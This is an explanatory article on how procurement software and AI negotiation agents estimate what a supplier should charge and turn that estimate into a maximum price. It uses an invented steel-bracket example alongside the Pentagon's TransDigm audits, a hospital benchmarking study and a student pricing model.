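# AI negotiation agents in procurement: how maximum supplier prices are set and how far people can override them

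## What is a maximum supplier price, and where does it enter a purchase?

A maximum supplier price is the highest price a purchasing tool recommends paying when a supplier asks for a price or a price rise. Buyers kept such limits in memos or in their heads long before they had software for it. Software now calculates the limit from past prices, competitors' prices and changes in commodity prices. In some companies, an AI agent then negotiates with the supplier within that limit.

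Take a manufacturer that buys a steel bracket at 10.00 a unit, 20,000 of them a year. The supplier writes that steel and energy have become dearer and that it wants 11.20 from next month. That is a rise of 12%, or 24,000 a year, and the software must advise the buyer how much of it to accept. (The bracket and its figures are invented.)

### From the supplier's email to the order

The request passes through eight steps: intake, data check, price estimate, maximum price, bargaining, sign-off, order and record.

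At intake, the buyer typically has an email giving a percentage increase, a reason and a deadline. Pactum's *Your Suppliers Are Overcharging You. You Just Can’t Prove It Yet* (2026) puts the volume at 20 to 30 requests in an average week and the checking time at two to three hours each. That would add up to 40 to 90 hours of checking a week, which would help explain why some price increases go through unexamined. But Pactum sells agents that do this checking, and it gives no source for either figure.

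Before anyone compares 10.00 with 11.20, somebody has to check that both prices are for the same thing: the same drawing, coating, order quantity and delivery terms. They also have to check that the contract allows a price rise at all. At SIBUR, a Russian petrochemicals company, chasing suppliers for missing information took up to 80% of specialists' time in the technical review of offers, according to company figures in CNews' *СИБУР в семь раз ускорил технический анализ предложений поставщиков с помощью ИИ* (2026). SIBUR's agent now compares each offer with the specification, finds gaps and contradictions, and drafts questions to the supplier. The company says the first check runs seven times faster. SIBUR uses the agent on technical documents rather than prices, but a maximum price is useless if it was set for a different part.

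The next step is to estimate what the bracket should cost now, using methods that range from a simple steel index to a full cost model. The traditional method is comparison. According to the US government's *Contract Pricing Reference Guide*, price analysis always involves comparing a price with other prices. Tools can now do this in real time. In Коммерсантъ's *Мы сейчас не готовы отдавать принятие решений искусственному интеллекту* (2026), Olga Ziganshina, who runs procurement automation at the fertiliser company EuroChem, describes a tool that gives buyers a market price range even for materials the company has never bought. Pactum's agent also rates the request as justified, partially justified, overstated or unsupported.

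The tool derives the maximum price from the estimate, say 10.70 for the bracket. Human negotiators had an earlier version of this step. Under a US Department of Energy guide, written mainly for cases where a contractor asks for more money on an existing contract, the contracting officer writes a plan before talks begin. The plan includes a cost objective, a profit or fee objective, and an explanation of both sides' positions.

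Either a person with 10.70 on the screen or a negotiation agent may do the bargaining. The agent is often built on a large language model. It reads the supplier's message, works out a next step towards the goal its owner has set, and uses other software, such as a price database or an ordering system, to carry it out. A rule-based chatbot, by contrast, follows a script and can handle only the replies its programmers anticipated.

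Sometimes the buyer and the supplier each use an agent. In November 2026 PhosAgro, a Russian fertiliser maker, bought 100 tonnes of a chemical reagent from an Indian supplier this way, on a platform run by Sber, a Russian bank. According to Sber's press release, carried in ПРАЙМ's *ИИ-агенты из России и Индии провели трансграничную сделку на платформе "Сбера* (2026), the buyer's agent asked the supplier's agent for a quote, and the two agreed on price, volume and delivery terms within the authority each company had granted its agent.

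An officer, the person with legal or delegated authority to commit the organisation, then approves or refuses the price. After approval, the order goes out, and the system stores the request, the evidence and the outcome. In the PhosAgro deal, according to АиФ's *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку*, each side recorded its part on a blockchain so that nobody could alter it afterwards. Even an ordinary database entry can affect later purchases, because the tool compares next year's request with the price the buyer agrees to pay for the bracket this year, so one overpayment can make the next look normal.

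### Several prices for one bracket

People who talk about "the right price" for the bracket may mean any of the last four figures below.

| Price | Bracket | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Current price | 10.00 | the existing contract |
| Price request | 11.20 | what the supplier asks for |
| Target price | 10.30 | what the buyer hopes to reach |
| Should-cost estimate | 10.45 | materials, labour, energy, overhead and a normal margin |
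| Maximum price | 10.70 | the estimate, plus the buyer's policy |
| Walk-away price | 10.95 | the buyer's best alternative |

The walk-away price, which economists call the reservation price, depends on what the buyer would do if the talks failed. *Reservation price*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes how to find it. The buyer lists the plausible alternatives, values each, picks the best, and works out the price at which a deal stops being better than that alternative. Suppose a second supplier quotes 10.60 for the bracket. Moving the work there would cost 7,000 in tooling and test samples, or 0.35 a unit over a year's purchases. The walk-away price is therefore 10.95, at which the buyer does equally well with either supplier.

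A should-cost estimate is based on the cost of production, not on the buyer's alternatives. In the UK, the Cabinet Office's *Should Cost Modelling* (2021) defines it as a forecast of what a public service or works project should cost over its whole life, including risk and profit. Officials use the model to set their negotiating position and normally keep it from bidders during negotiation. They also use it to identify prices that are too low, and a complex bid more than 10% below the estimate goes to a central team for review. For the bracket, a quote below about 9.40 would trigger that review.

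Under the US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Should-cost review* (2026), reviewers examine a contractor's workforce, methods, materials, equipment and management rather than assume that its past costs reflect efficient operation. If the bracket maker scraps far more steel than a competent workshop would, this kind of should-cost estimate excludes the cost of the extra scrap. The supplier's real costs may then be above 10.45, so it may not be bluffing if it refuses that price.

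The target price is the price a buyer hopes to pay, and it can be below the should-cost estimate. A research review cited by the Program on Negotiation found that negotiators with specific, challenging goals consistently did better than those with low or vague ones. The review was of human negotiators, but it is some reason to give an AI agent a target as well as a ceiling. *From AI Assistance to Agentic Orchestration with Applied AI* (2026), by the consultancy BCG, describes a negotiation assistant that suggests targets for the buyer to review and edit.

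The maximum price is the only one of the four that is purely a rule. It is set above the should-cost estimate because the estimate may be wrong, and normally below the walk-away price because the buyer wants to keep some of the deal's value. A badly set maximum leads to one of the two mistakes that the Program on Negotiation says a known reservation price prevents. If the bracket's maximum price is 11.10, an agent may accept 11.05 even though the second supplier would have cost only 10.95. If it is 10.70, the agent will refuse a supplier that cannot go below 10.80, even though accepting 10.80 would have saved the buyer 0.15 a unit, or 3,000 a year, compared with switching. Any maximum below the walk-away price carries that second risk, so someone has to be able to notice it and raise the maximum.

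### The bargaining range

The supplier also has a walk-away price, the lowest it will accept rather than lose the order. Suppose it is 10.40. Rowe's *More Terms in Negotiation* calls the gap between the two walk-away prices the bargaining range. For the bracket, it runs from 10.40 to 10.95, which is 0.55 a unit or 11,000 a year. Any price inside the range leaves both sides better off than no deal, and they bargain over how to split the difference. An agent that respects a ceiling of 10.70 can settle only between 10.40 and 10.70.

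Buyers' and suppliers' target prices typically do not overlap, but their walk-away prices often do, according to O'Reilly's *The Bargaining Zone and the Negotiation Dance*, a negotiation textbook extract. For example, if a buyer aims for 10.30 and a supplier asks for 11.20, the most the buyer would pay can still be 0.50 above the least the supplier would accept.

The range can also be negative. If the supplier could not go below 11.00, no price would suit both sides. According to Rowe, talks then fail unless one side's walk-away price changes. A longer contract or larger batches could lower the supplier's minimum. When a negotiation covers several issues, a walk-away point is a package of terms, as the Program on Negotiation notes, and a single maximum price captures only part of it. For example, a price of 10.75 with an extra month to pay may be better for the buyer than 10.70 without it.

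The buyer does not know that the supplier's minimum is 10.40 and has to infer it from hints. The Program on Negotiation warns that negotiators are often overconfident about such inferences. Software that shows a figure to two decimal places does not remove the uncertainty and may hide it.

### Whose price is the competitor's price?

*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) lists "competitor behavior" among the things AI tools can track in real time. The phrase could describe two quite different kinds of data.

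One is the rival-supplier price, which is what another bracket maker quotes or what the tool estimates it would charge. The second supplier's 10.60 is an example. A rival-supplier price directly affects the walk-away price because the buyer can act on it.

The other is the rival-buyer price, which is what other manufacturers pay for a similar bracket. Buyers usually see it through a benchmark that pools many companies' purchases. Suppose the benchmark shows 10.20. The buyer cannot order at that price because it comes from someone else's contract, perhaps for ten times the volume, so it does not change the walk-away price. The buyer can still use it to estimate how low the supplier might go, and it is strong evidence if the other buyer uses the same supplier.

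Pooling the prices that buyers pay also carries more legal risk than collecting quotes from several suppliers, which is ordinary purchasing. The buyers may compete with one another, and competition law restricts the exchange of sensitive price information between competitors. If most bracket buyers set their ceilings from the same pooled data, they could end up making the supplier the same offer without speaking to each other. So a buyer who sees "competitor estimate" on a screen needs to find out whether it comes from supplier quotes or from other buyers' prices before relying on it.

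### What the person does at each stage of automation

Revilla and Saenz divide automated negotiation into three stages, and the main difference between them is where the person stands.

At the assisted stage, the software prepares material for the person who negotiates, and sends nothing to the supplier on its own initiative. One utilities company uses a contract tool that spots an early-renewal opportunity, drafts the new contract and may also write the covering email, but does not send it. In the bracket example, the tool would show the buyer 10.70, the reasons for that figure and a draft reply, and the buyer would decide what to offer. EuroChem has chosen this stage. Ziganshina says in the title of her interview that the company is not ready to hand decisions to AI.

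Semi-autonomous systems negotiate with the supplier directly, but only within set limits. They can accept pre-approved clauses or adjust a price within a band. A person approves the price limits at the start and, in Revilla and Saenz's example from the shipping company Maersk, the final agreement. An agent might bring the price of the bracket down to 10.55, and an officer would then accept or reject it. The PhosAgro purchase also belongs in this group because people watched the process and approved the result, as АиФ reported. The announcement, however, said the agents made the deal by themselves.

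At the fully autonomous stage, the software negotiates and closes deals within guardrails, and no person approves individual agreements. Revilla and Saenz give the example of Walmart, which uses AI this way to settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods. People still choose the goods, set the limits and handle the cases the agent cannot settle, but only before or after the bargaining.

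The role of the maximum price changes as negotiation becomes more automated. At the assisted stage, 10.70 is advice, and the software need not stop a buyer from agreeing to 10.80 on the telephone. Once an agent does the bargaining, 10.70 should become a hard limit that the software will not exceed unless someone with authority changes the setting. With full autonomy, if the same system also calculates the maximum price, an error in the estimate can reach a signed order before anyone has looked at it.

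Companies accept that risk most readily in tail spend, the many small purchases that buyers rarely have time to negotiate. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had standard terms that often nobody negotiated; hiring enough buyers to negotiate with them would have cost more than it brought in. In the bracket example, lowering the price by 0.50 saves 10,000 a year on 20,000 units but only 200 on 400 units, and two or three hours of a buyer's time could use up most of that 200.

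Tail spend is also where the tool has the least usable data. Romano (2026), in *From Automation to Autonomy*, lists duplicate supplier records, inconsistent product descriptions, missing category codes and one-off purchases, and says that AI working from such data misclassifies purchases and produces inaccurate savings recommendations. The purchases that are easiest to hand over to an agent are therefore often those where its maximum price is least reliable and a person is least likely to be checking.

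## How do tools estimate what a supplier should charge?

Before a tool can recommend a maximum price for the bracket, it must estimate what the supplier should charge now that steel, labour and energy cost more. It can base the estimate on the prices the buyer has paid before, what competitors charge or pay, or changes in commodity prices, all of which involve easy arithmetic, though mistakes can be expensive.

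Past prices and benchmarks show what suppliers managed to charge, but what a supplier needs to charge depends on its costs, which suppliers seldom disclose.

### Past prices

An old price is rarely for quite the same purchase. Suppose the buyer's records contain an order from eighteen months ago for a nearly identical bracket at 9.20. To make that figure comparable, the tool has to adjust it four times:

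- **Volume.** The old order was for 40,000 units. At 20,000 the supplier spreads its set-up costs over fewer pieces, so the tool adds 4% and gets 9.57.
- **Specification.** The old bracket had no coating. Coating costs 0.35, which makes 9.92.
- **Date.** An index of metal-product prices has risen 6% since then, which makes 10.51.
- **Terms.** The buyer paid for the old order after 30 days and now pays after 60. A month's interest adds 0.8%, which makes 10.60.

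All four adjustments are partly guesswork. If the volume effect were 2% instead of 4%, the result would be 10.40 instead of 10.60, and at 7% it would be 10.89. A tool can estimate the volume effect from hundreds of past orders, but for a part that the buyer has ordered only twice, somebody has to pick a number. A typical error of 0.40 therefore seems a reasonable estimate.

None of these adjustments corrects an old price that was too high to begin with. The clearest evidence comes from TransDigm, an American maker of aircraft spare parts, which estimated that 80% of its 2017 sales revenue came from products that nobody else supplied. The US Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019) examined 47 parts that the department had bought on 113 contracts between January 2015 and January 2017. It used the company's own cost figures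 and counted any profit above 15% of cost as excess. Only one part was within that limit. The department had paid $26.2 million for the other 46, of which $16.1 million was excess profit.

The officers who approved these prices had followed the rules. For 34 of the parts, the price was justified by price history, and in 33 of those cases an officer compared the offer with earlier prices. For the other part, the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys most of the military's spare parts, used an automated award system that looks up past prices and calculates an adjusted lowest price for the quantity being bought. That system did much the same job as the history module of a modern pricing tool, and it also approved an excessive price, though a single contract proves little about automation.

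In 2015 an officer buying one part saw that the agency had last paid $4,135 for it, in 2012. The officer negotiated TransDigm down from its opening offer and recorded a saving of $53,125, but the auditors calculated that TransDigm earned $141,749 in excess profit on the same order. Between 2007 and 2017 the price of the part rose by 491%, while the producer price index that the auditors used for comparison rose by 15.9%.

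Defence buying rules allow an officer to rely on a previous price as long as it has not risen by more than 25% within a year. A rise of 491% over ten years averages about 19% a year, so it would have passed this test every time if it had come in even steps. A tool that flags only unusual jumps from the last price would also miss a steady rise like this.

For 29 of the 34 parts, the price already appeared excessive at the first purchase, before any gradual increase. The auditors compared those first prices with costs from 2015 and 2016 without adjusting for inflation. Omitting that adjustment would normally make the early prices look more reasonable than they were.

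The 15% limit is debatable because the auditors borrowed it from rules for other types of contract. But their totals imply that the 46 parts cost TransDigm about $8.8 million to make, and even if a profit of 100% of cost were acceptable, at least $8.6 million of the payments would still be excess.

A second audit two years later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021), had much the same result. It covered 107 parts on 153 contracts, and contracting officers had justified the prices on 104 of those contracts by comparing them with past prices. The auditors found at least $20.8 million in excess profit, spread over 150 contracts. In January 2018, for example, an officer approved the price of a pipe coupling because it was exactly the same as the previous May. TransDigm's excess profit at that price was 1,697.7% of cost, so the department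 was overpaying by the same amount as before.

TransDigm disputed the presentation in a statement carried by BloombergQuint's *TransDigm Faulted at Pentagon for $21 Million in Excess Profits*. The company pointed out that the auditors had found no wrongdoing, and it said that stating profit as a percentage of cost was misleading because businesses normally state it as a percentage of revenue. That is a reasonable complaint about the four-digit percentages, since the excess ranged from 2.4% to 97.1% when measured against revenue, but it doesn't change the dollar amounts. TransDigm had repaid the $16.1 million from the first audit, according to Inside Defense. After the second, the Defense Logistics Agency asked for the $20.8 million as well, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Pentagon Seeks Refunds as Pressure Piles on Spare Parts Maker TransDigm*.

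These audits do not show that price history is useless. The 2019 sample was not random, and TransDigm was the only maker of 39 of the 47 parts in it. Where several firms can make a part, a competitor has a reason to undercut an inflated price before it becomes the norm. The bracket buyer, who has a second supplier, is therefore in a much better position than the Pentagon was. But the problem goes beyond TransDigm, as the DoD Office of Inspector General (2019) told Congress, and any buyer with a sole supplier should expect it.

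Cost data revealed the overpayment in both audits. In the 2019 audit, the only part with a reasonable profit, 11%, was also the only one for which the officer had used cost data. Officers had asked for this data on 16 of the 47 contracts that the auditors examined in detail, and TransDigm refused 15 times. A pricing tool cannot force a supplier to disclose its costs either, but it could record why the buyer accepted each past price and give little weight to any price justified only by an earlier one.

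### Competitors' prices

To use a competitor's price, the tool first has to match products. This is easiest for goods with a manufacturer's part number, such as electronic components. A bracket made to the buyer's own drawing has no exact match, so the tool has to look for brackets of similar weight, steel grade, number of bends and coating, and then adjust for the differences. If it matches the bracket with one made of a cheaper grade, the estimate will be too low and the supplier can fairly object. But accepting only near-perfect matches may leave the tool with just two or three prices.

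Matching produces a spread of prices, which is more informative to a buyer than the average. Suppose the buyer pays 10.00 and the average elsewhere is 9.70. If the middle half of buyers pay between 9.20 and 10.20, then 10.00 is unremarkable. If they pay between 9.65 and 9.75, the buyer is paying well above the usual range and has reason to find out why.

Lytica sells price benchmarks for electronic components. According to Logistics Viewpoints' *Lytica and the Emergence of a Pricing Science Layer in Procurement*, it pools anonymised transactions from many buyers, ranks each company's price within the distribution, and estimates a competitive range that the buyer can use in negotiations. The article draws on a briefing from Lytica and reports no independent test of whether the ranges are accurate or save money.

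In the bracket example, the other manufacturer pays 10.20 but perhaps buys ten times the volume. Suppose the benchmark comes to 10.90 after adjusting for volume and the latest rise in steel prices. The two purchases are only loosely comparable, so the typical error is 0.60.

Quotes from rival suppliers may be less independent than they look. In the DoD Office of Inspector General's 2019 sample, TransDigm and four other firms bid on one part. All four planned to buy the part from TransDigm, the only manufacturer, and the excess profit was 259% of cost. Software that counted bids would have reported healthy competition. It would need data on where each bidder gets its goods to detect the problem.

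#### What hospitals did with a benchmark

Good evidence on whether seeing other buyers' prices helps a buyer negotiate comes from American hospitals. In *Transparency and Negotiated Prices* (2019; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020), Grennan and Swanson studied hospitals that subscribed to a benchmarking database between 2009 and 2014. Subscribers could see how much they would have saved by paying the average or lowest price other members paid for the same product.

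The design relies on hospitals having joined at different dates. Each new member handed over its purchase orders for the twelve months before it joined, so Grennan and Swanson could compare what a hospital paid before and after it first saw the data. They then compared that change with the trend at hospitals that had joined earlier or would join later. They tracked prices within each pairing of hospital and brand, so that a hospital that always paid more for one brand would not distort the result. In the months before hospitals joined, their prices did not diverge significantly from the trend elsewhere, which makes it less likely that they joined just as their prices were about to fall anyway.

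The main product in the study was the coronary stent, a small tube that holds a heart artery open. The 508 facilities in the sample paid about $1,615 per stent on average before they saw the benchmark. Hospitals paid quite different prices for identical products, and neither their size nor the quantity they bought explained most of the difference.

| Stent purchases | Change in price after seeing the benchmark |
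|---|---|
| All | −$3 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Most expensive fifth | −$27 |
| Most expensive fifth, lower volume | −$17 |
| Most expensive fifth, high volume | −$71 |

The benchmark had almost no effect on average, but a fair amount of effect for hospitals that had been paying too much. The effect also depended on purchase volume, presumably because reading the data and reopening a contract takes time, which is only worthwhile when enough money is at stake.

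Contracts also delayed savings. Only about 9% of the monthly observations showed a renegotiated price. When a high-paying hospital did renegotiate, it saved about $75 a stent, compared with $27 across all months. A year after joining, the price fall for this group had reached $96. A benchmark helps little until the buyer has a chance to use it, such as when a supplier asks for a price rise.

Grennan and Swanson also tested why the benchmark worked. Negotiators might have learned from it how low a supplier was willing to go, or buyers might have worked harder because hospital managers could use it to see who was negotiating badly. New stent brands helped separate the two explanations. For the first few months after a launch, the database held no prices for the new brand, but buyers at member hospitals already knew that their managers could check on them later. If monitoring were the cause,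 prices should have fallen straight away. The clear fall came only once the database held prices for the new brand, which favours the first explanation.

The pattern was similar across 52 product categories, but the savings were modest. Hospitals that had paid high prices for large volumes saved 3.9% on stents, artificial joints and other devices that doctors choose, and 1.6% on commodities such as gloves.

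However, some hospitals that had been paying low prices for doctor-chosen devices seemed to pay about 1.4% more after joining. This could happen if suppliers become reluctant to give discounts that other customers will see. But the finding is fragile. When Grennan and Swanson estimated the effect for low-price hospitals separately, the result was a 0.7% fall.

I think the main lesson for a pricing tool is to treat the benchmark as evidence of overpayment and be careful about using it for anything else. A buyer that pays less than most others learns from the benchmark that it could be paying more. A sensible negotiator wouldn't mention this to the supplier, but a tool that averages the benchmark into its estimate will automatically raise that estimate. The hospital data come from people who looked at a screen and decided what to do, so this lesson goes a little beyond what the study tested.

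### Commodity movements

The third method starts from the current price and asks how much the supplier's costs have changed since the two sides agreed it:

price rise = sum of (cost share × input change)

The cost share is the part of the bracket's price that goes on a given input.

| Input | Share of price | Change | Effect on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 40% | +15% | +6% |
| Labour | 25% | +4% | +1% |
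| Energy | 10% | +10% | +1% |
| Everything else | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | +8% |

The justified rise is 8%, which takes the bracket from 10.00 to 10.80. The supplier asked for 12%. With the same labour and energy figures, steel would have had to rise by 25% to justify that, so the buyer can ask the supplier whether it did.

The formula assumes that the materials in each bracket stay the same. If each bracket contains 4.00 worth of steel and the price of steel rises by 15%, the same amount of steel costs 0.60 more. The formula ignores that the supplier could use less steel or switch to a cheaper source, so it tends to overstate the rise over a longer period.

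In practice, buyers and suppliers argue mostly about the shares. A supplier has a reason to overstate the share of any input whose price has risen. If steel is 30% of the price rather than 40%, and the other 10% belongs under costs that have not changed, the justified rise falls from 8% to 6.5%. A supplier may also give the share as a percentage of its costs, which is higher than the share of the price because the price includes profit.

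The table keeps the supplier's profit fixed as an amount of money. If that profit is 1.00, it was 10% of the old price but is only 9.3% of the new price of 10.80, and the supplier may say that its margin has shrunk. Restoring the 10% would take a price of 10.89. The buyer can reply that it will cover higher costs but sees no reason to pay extra profit because steel went up. Neither position is absurd, and the tool's calculation has to follow one of them, preferably where the buyer can see which.

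The commodity formula also starts from the old price, so it has the TransDigm problem. It gives 10.80, well above the should-cost estimate of 10.45. Subtracting the table's 0.80 in cost increases from 10.45 gives 9.65, which is what the bracket should have cost before the increases. If the cost model is right, the buyer was already overpaying by 0.35, and the formula carries that overpayment into the new price.

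#### When the costs arrive

Commodity indexes show today's price, but the supplier may be using steel it bought earlier. If it holds three months of stock at the old price, the 6% for steel applies to only nine months of the coming year. The average justified rise over the year is then 6.5%, which gives a price of 10.65, and a rise "from next month" is too early.

Suppliers argue that the steel in their warehouses is worth today's price, whatever they paid for it, because they could sell it tomorrow. Economists would mostly agree. But a supplier that prices on replacement cost when steel prices rise should do the same when they fall, and buyers can reasonably hold it to whichever rule it picks.

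A supplier that fears a rise in steel prices can hedge by fixing its steel price in advance. If the bracket maker has fixed the price of 60% of this year's steel, only the other 40% costs more, so the steel effect falls from 6% to 2.4% and the justified rise is 4.4%, to 10.44. Whether the buyer should benefit is debatable, since the supplier took the risk and may have paid for the protection. If steel prices fell instead, the supplier would still be paying the higher fixed price, and a tool that follows the index would ask for a cut the supplier could not afford. The buyer usually cannot see the hedges, so the tool should at least allow for them in its error. For the bracket, a typical error of 0.30 on the 10.80 covers a mistake in the shares and some of the timing, but not a large hedge.

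Prices also tend to rise faster than they fall, a pattern economists call "rockets and feathers". Suppose the bracket's price rises from 10.00 to 10.80, then steel, labour and energy all return to their old levels, but the supplier gives back only half of the increase. The next increase starts from 10.40, even though the supplier's costs are the same as when it charged 10.00.

A tool that runs only when a price request arrives will make this worse, because suppliers write when their costs rise but not when they fall. A commodity-triggered agent fixes this by watching an index, such as the steel price. Once the price has fallen by, say, 5%, the agent recalculates the bracket and asks the supplier for a reduction. The agent can be simple, but it needs a reliable index and a contract that lets the buyer reopen the price. It also needs a rule for small movements, so that it doesn't keep contacting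 suppliers about trivial savings.

### Combining the estimates

The tool now has three estimates for the bracket, each with a typical error. (In statistics this is the standard error: if the errors follow the usual bell curve, the true figure lies within one standard error of the estimate about two times in three.)

| Source | Estimate | Typical error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity formula | 10.80 | 0.30 | 55% |
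| Adjusted past price | 10.60 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Benchmark | 10.90 | 0.60 | 14% |

A plain average would give the imprecise benchmark as much weight as the commodity formula. The standard alternative weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which is one divided by the square of its error. For the three sources this gives 11.1, 6.25 and 2.8, or 20.1 in total. Dividing each by the total gives the weights in the table. The weighted average is 10.75, and its error is one divided by the square root of 20.1, or 0.22.

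That 0.22 is smaller than any of the three errors it came from. The improvement is real if the sources' errors are independent, because when one source is too high, another will often be too low, and the errors partly cancel out.

The three estimates here are not independent. The commodity formula starts from the 10.00 the buyer pays now, and the adjusted history starts from a price the same buyer paid eighteen months ago. If the buyer is a poor negotiator, both estimates are too high. The benchmark may include this buyer's own purchases. All three may also use the same steel index to update old figures, in which case an error in the index would push them all in the same direction.

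Suppose the errors of each pair of sources have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always move together. With the same weights, the combined estimate then has an error of 0.31, slightly worse than the commodity formula alone, so adding the benchmark and the history gives an impression of agreement without improving accuracy.

If the error is 0.22, there is only about a 2% chance that the right price is as high as the 11.20 the supplier wants, so a buyer could refuse the request with some confidence. If the error is 0.31, the chance is about 7%. If all three sources share the same overpayment, the right price may be well below 10.75, and no calculation based on these sources would reveal it.

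A well-designed tool would estimate the correlation from past cases, or simply use the larger error when the sources overlap. Nobody observes what a supplier *should* have charged, so the tool can compare its old estimates only with the prices people eventually agreed. Its measured accuracy therefore depends partly on how well it predicts the buyer's habits.

The 10.75 estimate is also slightly above the 10.70 used earlier as the bracket's maximum price. To set a ceiling from an estimate, the buyer still has to decide how much risk to take in going above or below it.

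### Models that learn from past deals

A learned model derives its rules from past prices, whereas all the methods so far use rules that somebody wrote down. Learning the rules is attractive when there are hundreds of similar items and nobody has time to set a volume discount or cost share for each.

*Negotiation Buddy* (Rhee and Garza, 2025), a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes its method in more detail than vendors usually do. Rhee and Garza built a tool for the procurement team of a large pharmaceutical and medical technology company. The team moves its buyers between product categories, so they often negotiate for things they know little about. The tool predicts suppliers' rate cards, which list prices for different kinds of staff. The data covered software development services in China, with 11 suppliers, 45 roles and three levels of experience,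 in 2020, 2022 and 2024.

The model first clusters the combinations of supplier, role and experience into three groups with similar prices and price movements. It then estimates the rate with XGBoost, a widely used prediction method that builds a long series of small decision trees. The first tree uses a few yes-or-no questions (is this a senior role? is the year before 2022?) to sort the data, and predicts an average price for each set of answers. Each later tree predicts the error left by the trees before it, and the estimated rate is the sum of all the trees' predictions. The inputs are the supplier, role, experience, year, the group from the first step, and economic figures such as inflation and changes in labour and electricity costs.

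The predictions differed from the actual rates by 9.38% on average. The model explained about 96% of the variation in rates, but much of that variation is between roles such as junior tester and senior architect, and any buyer could have predicted that the architect would cost more. A natural baseline for comparison would be to assume that a supplier will charge what it charged last time, perhaps adjusted for inflation.

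An error of 9.38% on the bracket's 10.75 would be 1.01, while the requested increase was 1.20. An error of that size would be too large to tell a fair request from an inflated one, though prices for a standard metal part ought to be easier to predict than prices for software developers.

#### What the test measured

Rhee and Garza set aside 20% of the data for testing and also used cross-validation, where the software repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. These standard methods measure how well the model can fill in a missing rate after training on many others from the same suppliers and years. For example, a model predicting a senior tester's rate at one supplier in 2022 may have trained on the same tester's rates from 2020 and 2024.

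A buyer needs to predict next year's rate, which is harder. A fair test would be to train the model on data from 2020 and 2022 and measure how well it predicts 2024 rates, but Rhee and Garza report no such test. I would expect the error to be larger, because decision trees are bad at predicting beyond the years in their training data. A model of this kind would predict much the same rate for 2026 as for 2024 unless its other inputs differed.

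The groups from the first step may also have made the results look better than they should. The clustering used the rates from all three years, which are the same rates the model has to predict. If these included the test rates, the group assigned to each test case already contained information about the correct answer. This is an inference from the described method, and the project does not discuss it. Forming the groups from the training data alone would prevent this.

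Rhee and Garza present the tool as a proof of concept and leave trials with real procurement teams to future work, so the 9.38% figure is best treated as preliminary.

#### Explaining a prediction

A buyer cannot go to a supplier and say that four hundred decision trees think the price is too high. To explain the predictions, Rhee and Garza used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. It borrows an idea from game theory about how to share a joint profit fairly. Add the inputs to the model one at a time, note how much the prediction changes when each one joins, repeat this for every possible order, and take the average. The results always add up. If the average rate is 70 and the prediction is 84, SHAP might attribute +12 to seniority, +6 to the supplier and −4 to the year. (These figures are invented.)

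The year had the greatest influence on the predicted rate, and two of the suppliers were notably more expensive than the rest. Senior staff cost more than junior staff, as expected. Later years lowered the predicted rate, which Rhee and Garza call counterintuitive. They suggest that suppliers may not have passed on all their cost increases.

It is hard to conclude more than that from three years of data in one country. If inflation and the other economic inputs are annual national figures, each takes only three values. The model then cannot separate the effect of inflation from the effect of the year being 2022, and SHAP will divide the effect between them more or less arbitrarily. A buyer would have very weak grounds for telling a supplier that inflation accounted for exactly 3% of the price.

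The attributions for suppliers are probably more useful, since they are based on many roles. But SHAP explains only how the model reached its prediction. It does not show whether a supplier is expensive because it overcharges or because it provides better programmers.

A larger problem, which better testing would not solve, is that a model trained on past prices predicts what a supplier will charge rather than what it should charge. A model trained on the Pentagon's records would have learned to predict TransDigm's prices, and the more accurate its predictions, the more normal those prices would have looked. *Negotiation Buddy* is meant to help buyers judge whether they have got the best rate. If all the past prices were too high, its advice will be to stop negotiating too soon.

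#### Deals that never happened

The records used for training normally contain only completed purchases. When a buyer refuses a price and the supplier walks away, there is no order and often no entry in the data.

Suppose five suppliers make similar brackets, and the lowest prices they can accept are 10.20, 10.40, 10.60, 10.80 and 11.00. In the first year the buyer buys from all five at those prices, which average 10.60. The tool sets the next ceiling 0.10 above the average, at 10.70, and two suppliers drop out. The remaining three prices average 10.40, so the next ceiling is 10.50, and a third supplier drops out. After one more round the ceiling settles at 10.40 with two suppliers left. The buyer's reports show falling prices throughout, although no supplier's costs have changed.

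The loop can also push prices up. Suppose suppliers work out roughly where the maximum is and always settle at it. The tool estimates a price of 10.45, adds 0.25 and sets a maximum of 10.70, which the supplier gets. The next year, the tool uses 10.70 as the going rate, adds 0.25 again and sets a maximum of 10.95. The year after that, the maximum is 11.20, the price the supplier originally asked for.

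The outcome depends on the suppliers, who may leave if they have several customers to choose from, but can wait if the buyer has no alternative. A large company could have both problems at once in different categories, and its overall average might still look stable.

Rhee and Garza say a key strength of their tool is that it can retrain itself on the results of real negotiations. This could be a strength if the results include failed negotiations. The buyer needs to record the requests it refused, the supplier's last offer and what it paid instead. It should also mark every price that the tool capped, so that the model isn't trained to treat its own ceiling as evidence of market prices. And it needs some figures that did not pass through the tool, such as a fresh quote from a supplier that has never seen the ceiling, or a proper cost breakdown for a sample of parts each year. This takes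 more work than automatic retraining, and companies that bought the software to save work may be tempted to skip it.

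## How does an estimate become a maximum price?

The tool estimates that the bracket should cost 10.75, with a typical error of 0.22, and the supplier wants 11.20. Before the tool can turn the estimate into a maximum price, someone has to decide what the maximum is for. It could be the highest price that the evidence supports (11.03), the highest price that still beats the alternative (11.60), or the best final offer to make (10.90). Two correctly built tools could therefore give opposite advice about 11.20.

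### A limit based on the estimate's error

The simplest maximum price is a percentile of the estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 times the typical error above the middle estimate, or 10.75 + 1.28 × 0.22 = 11.03. There is only a 10% chance that the right price is higher than this, so the tool rejects a price of 11.20.

The result depends on the choice of percentile. With the larger error of 0.31, which allows for the overlap between the tool's sources, the 90th percentile is 11.15 and the tool still rejects the request. At the 95th percentile, the limit is 11.26 and the tool accepts it. A stricter limit stops more inflated requests but also more fair ones. If every supplier asked for exactly the right price, a limit at the 90th percentile would still stop about one request in ten.

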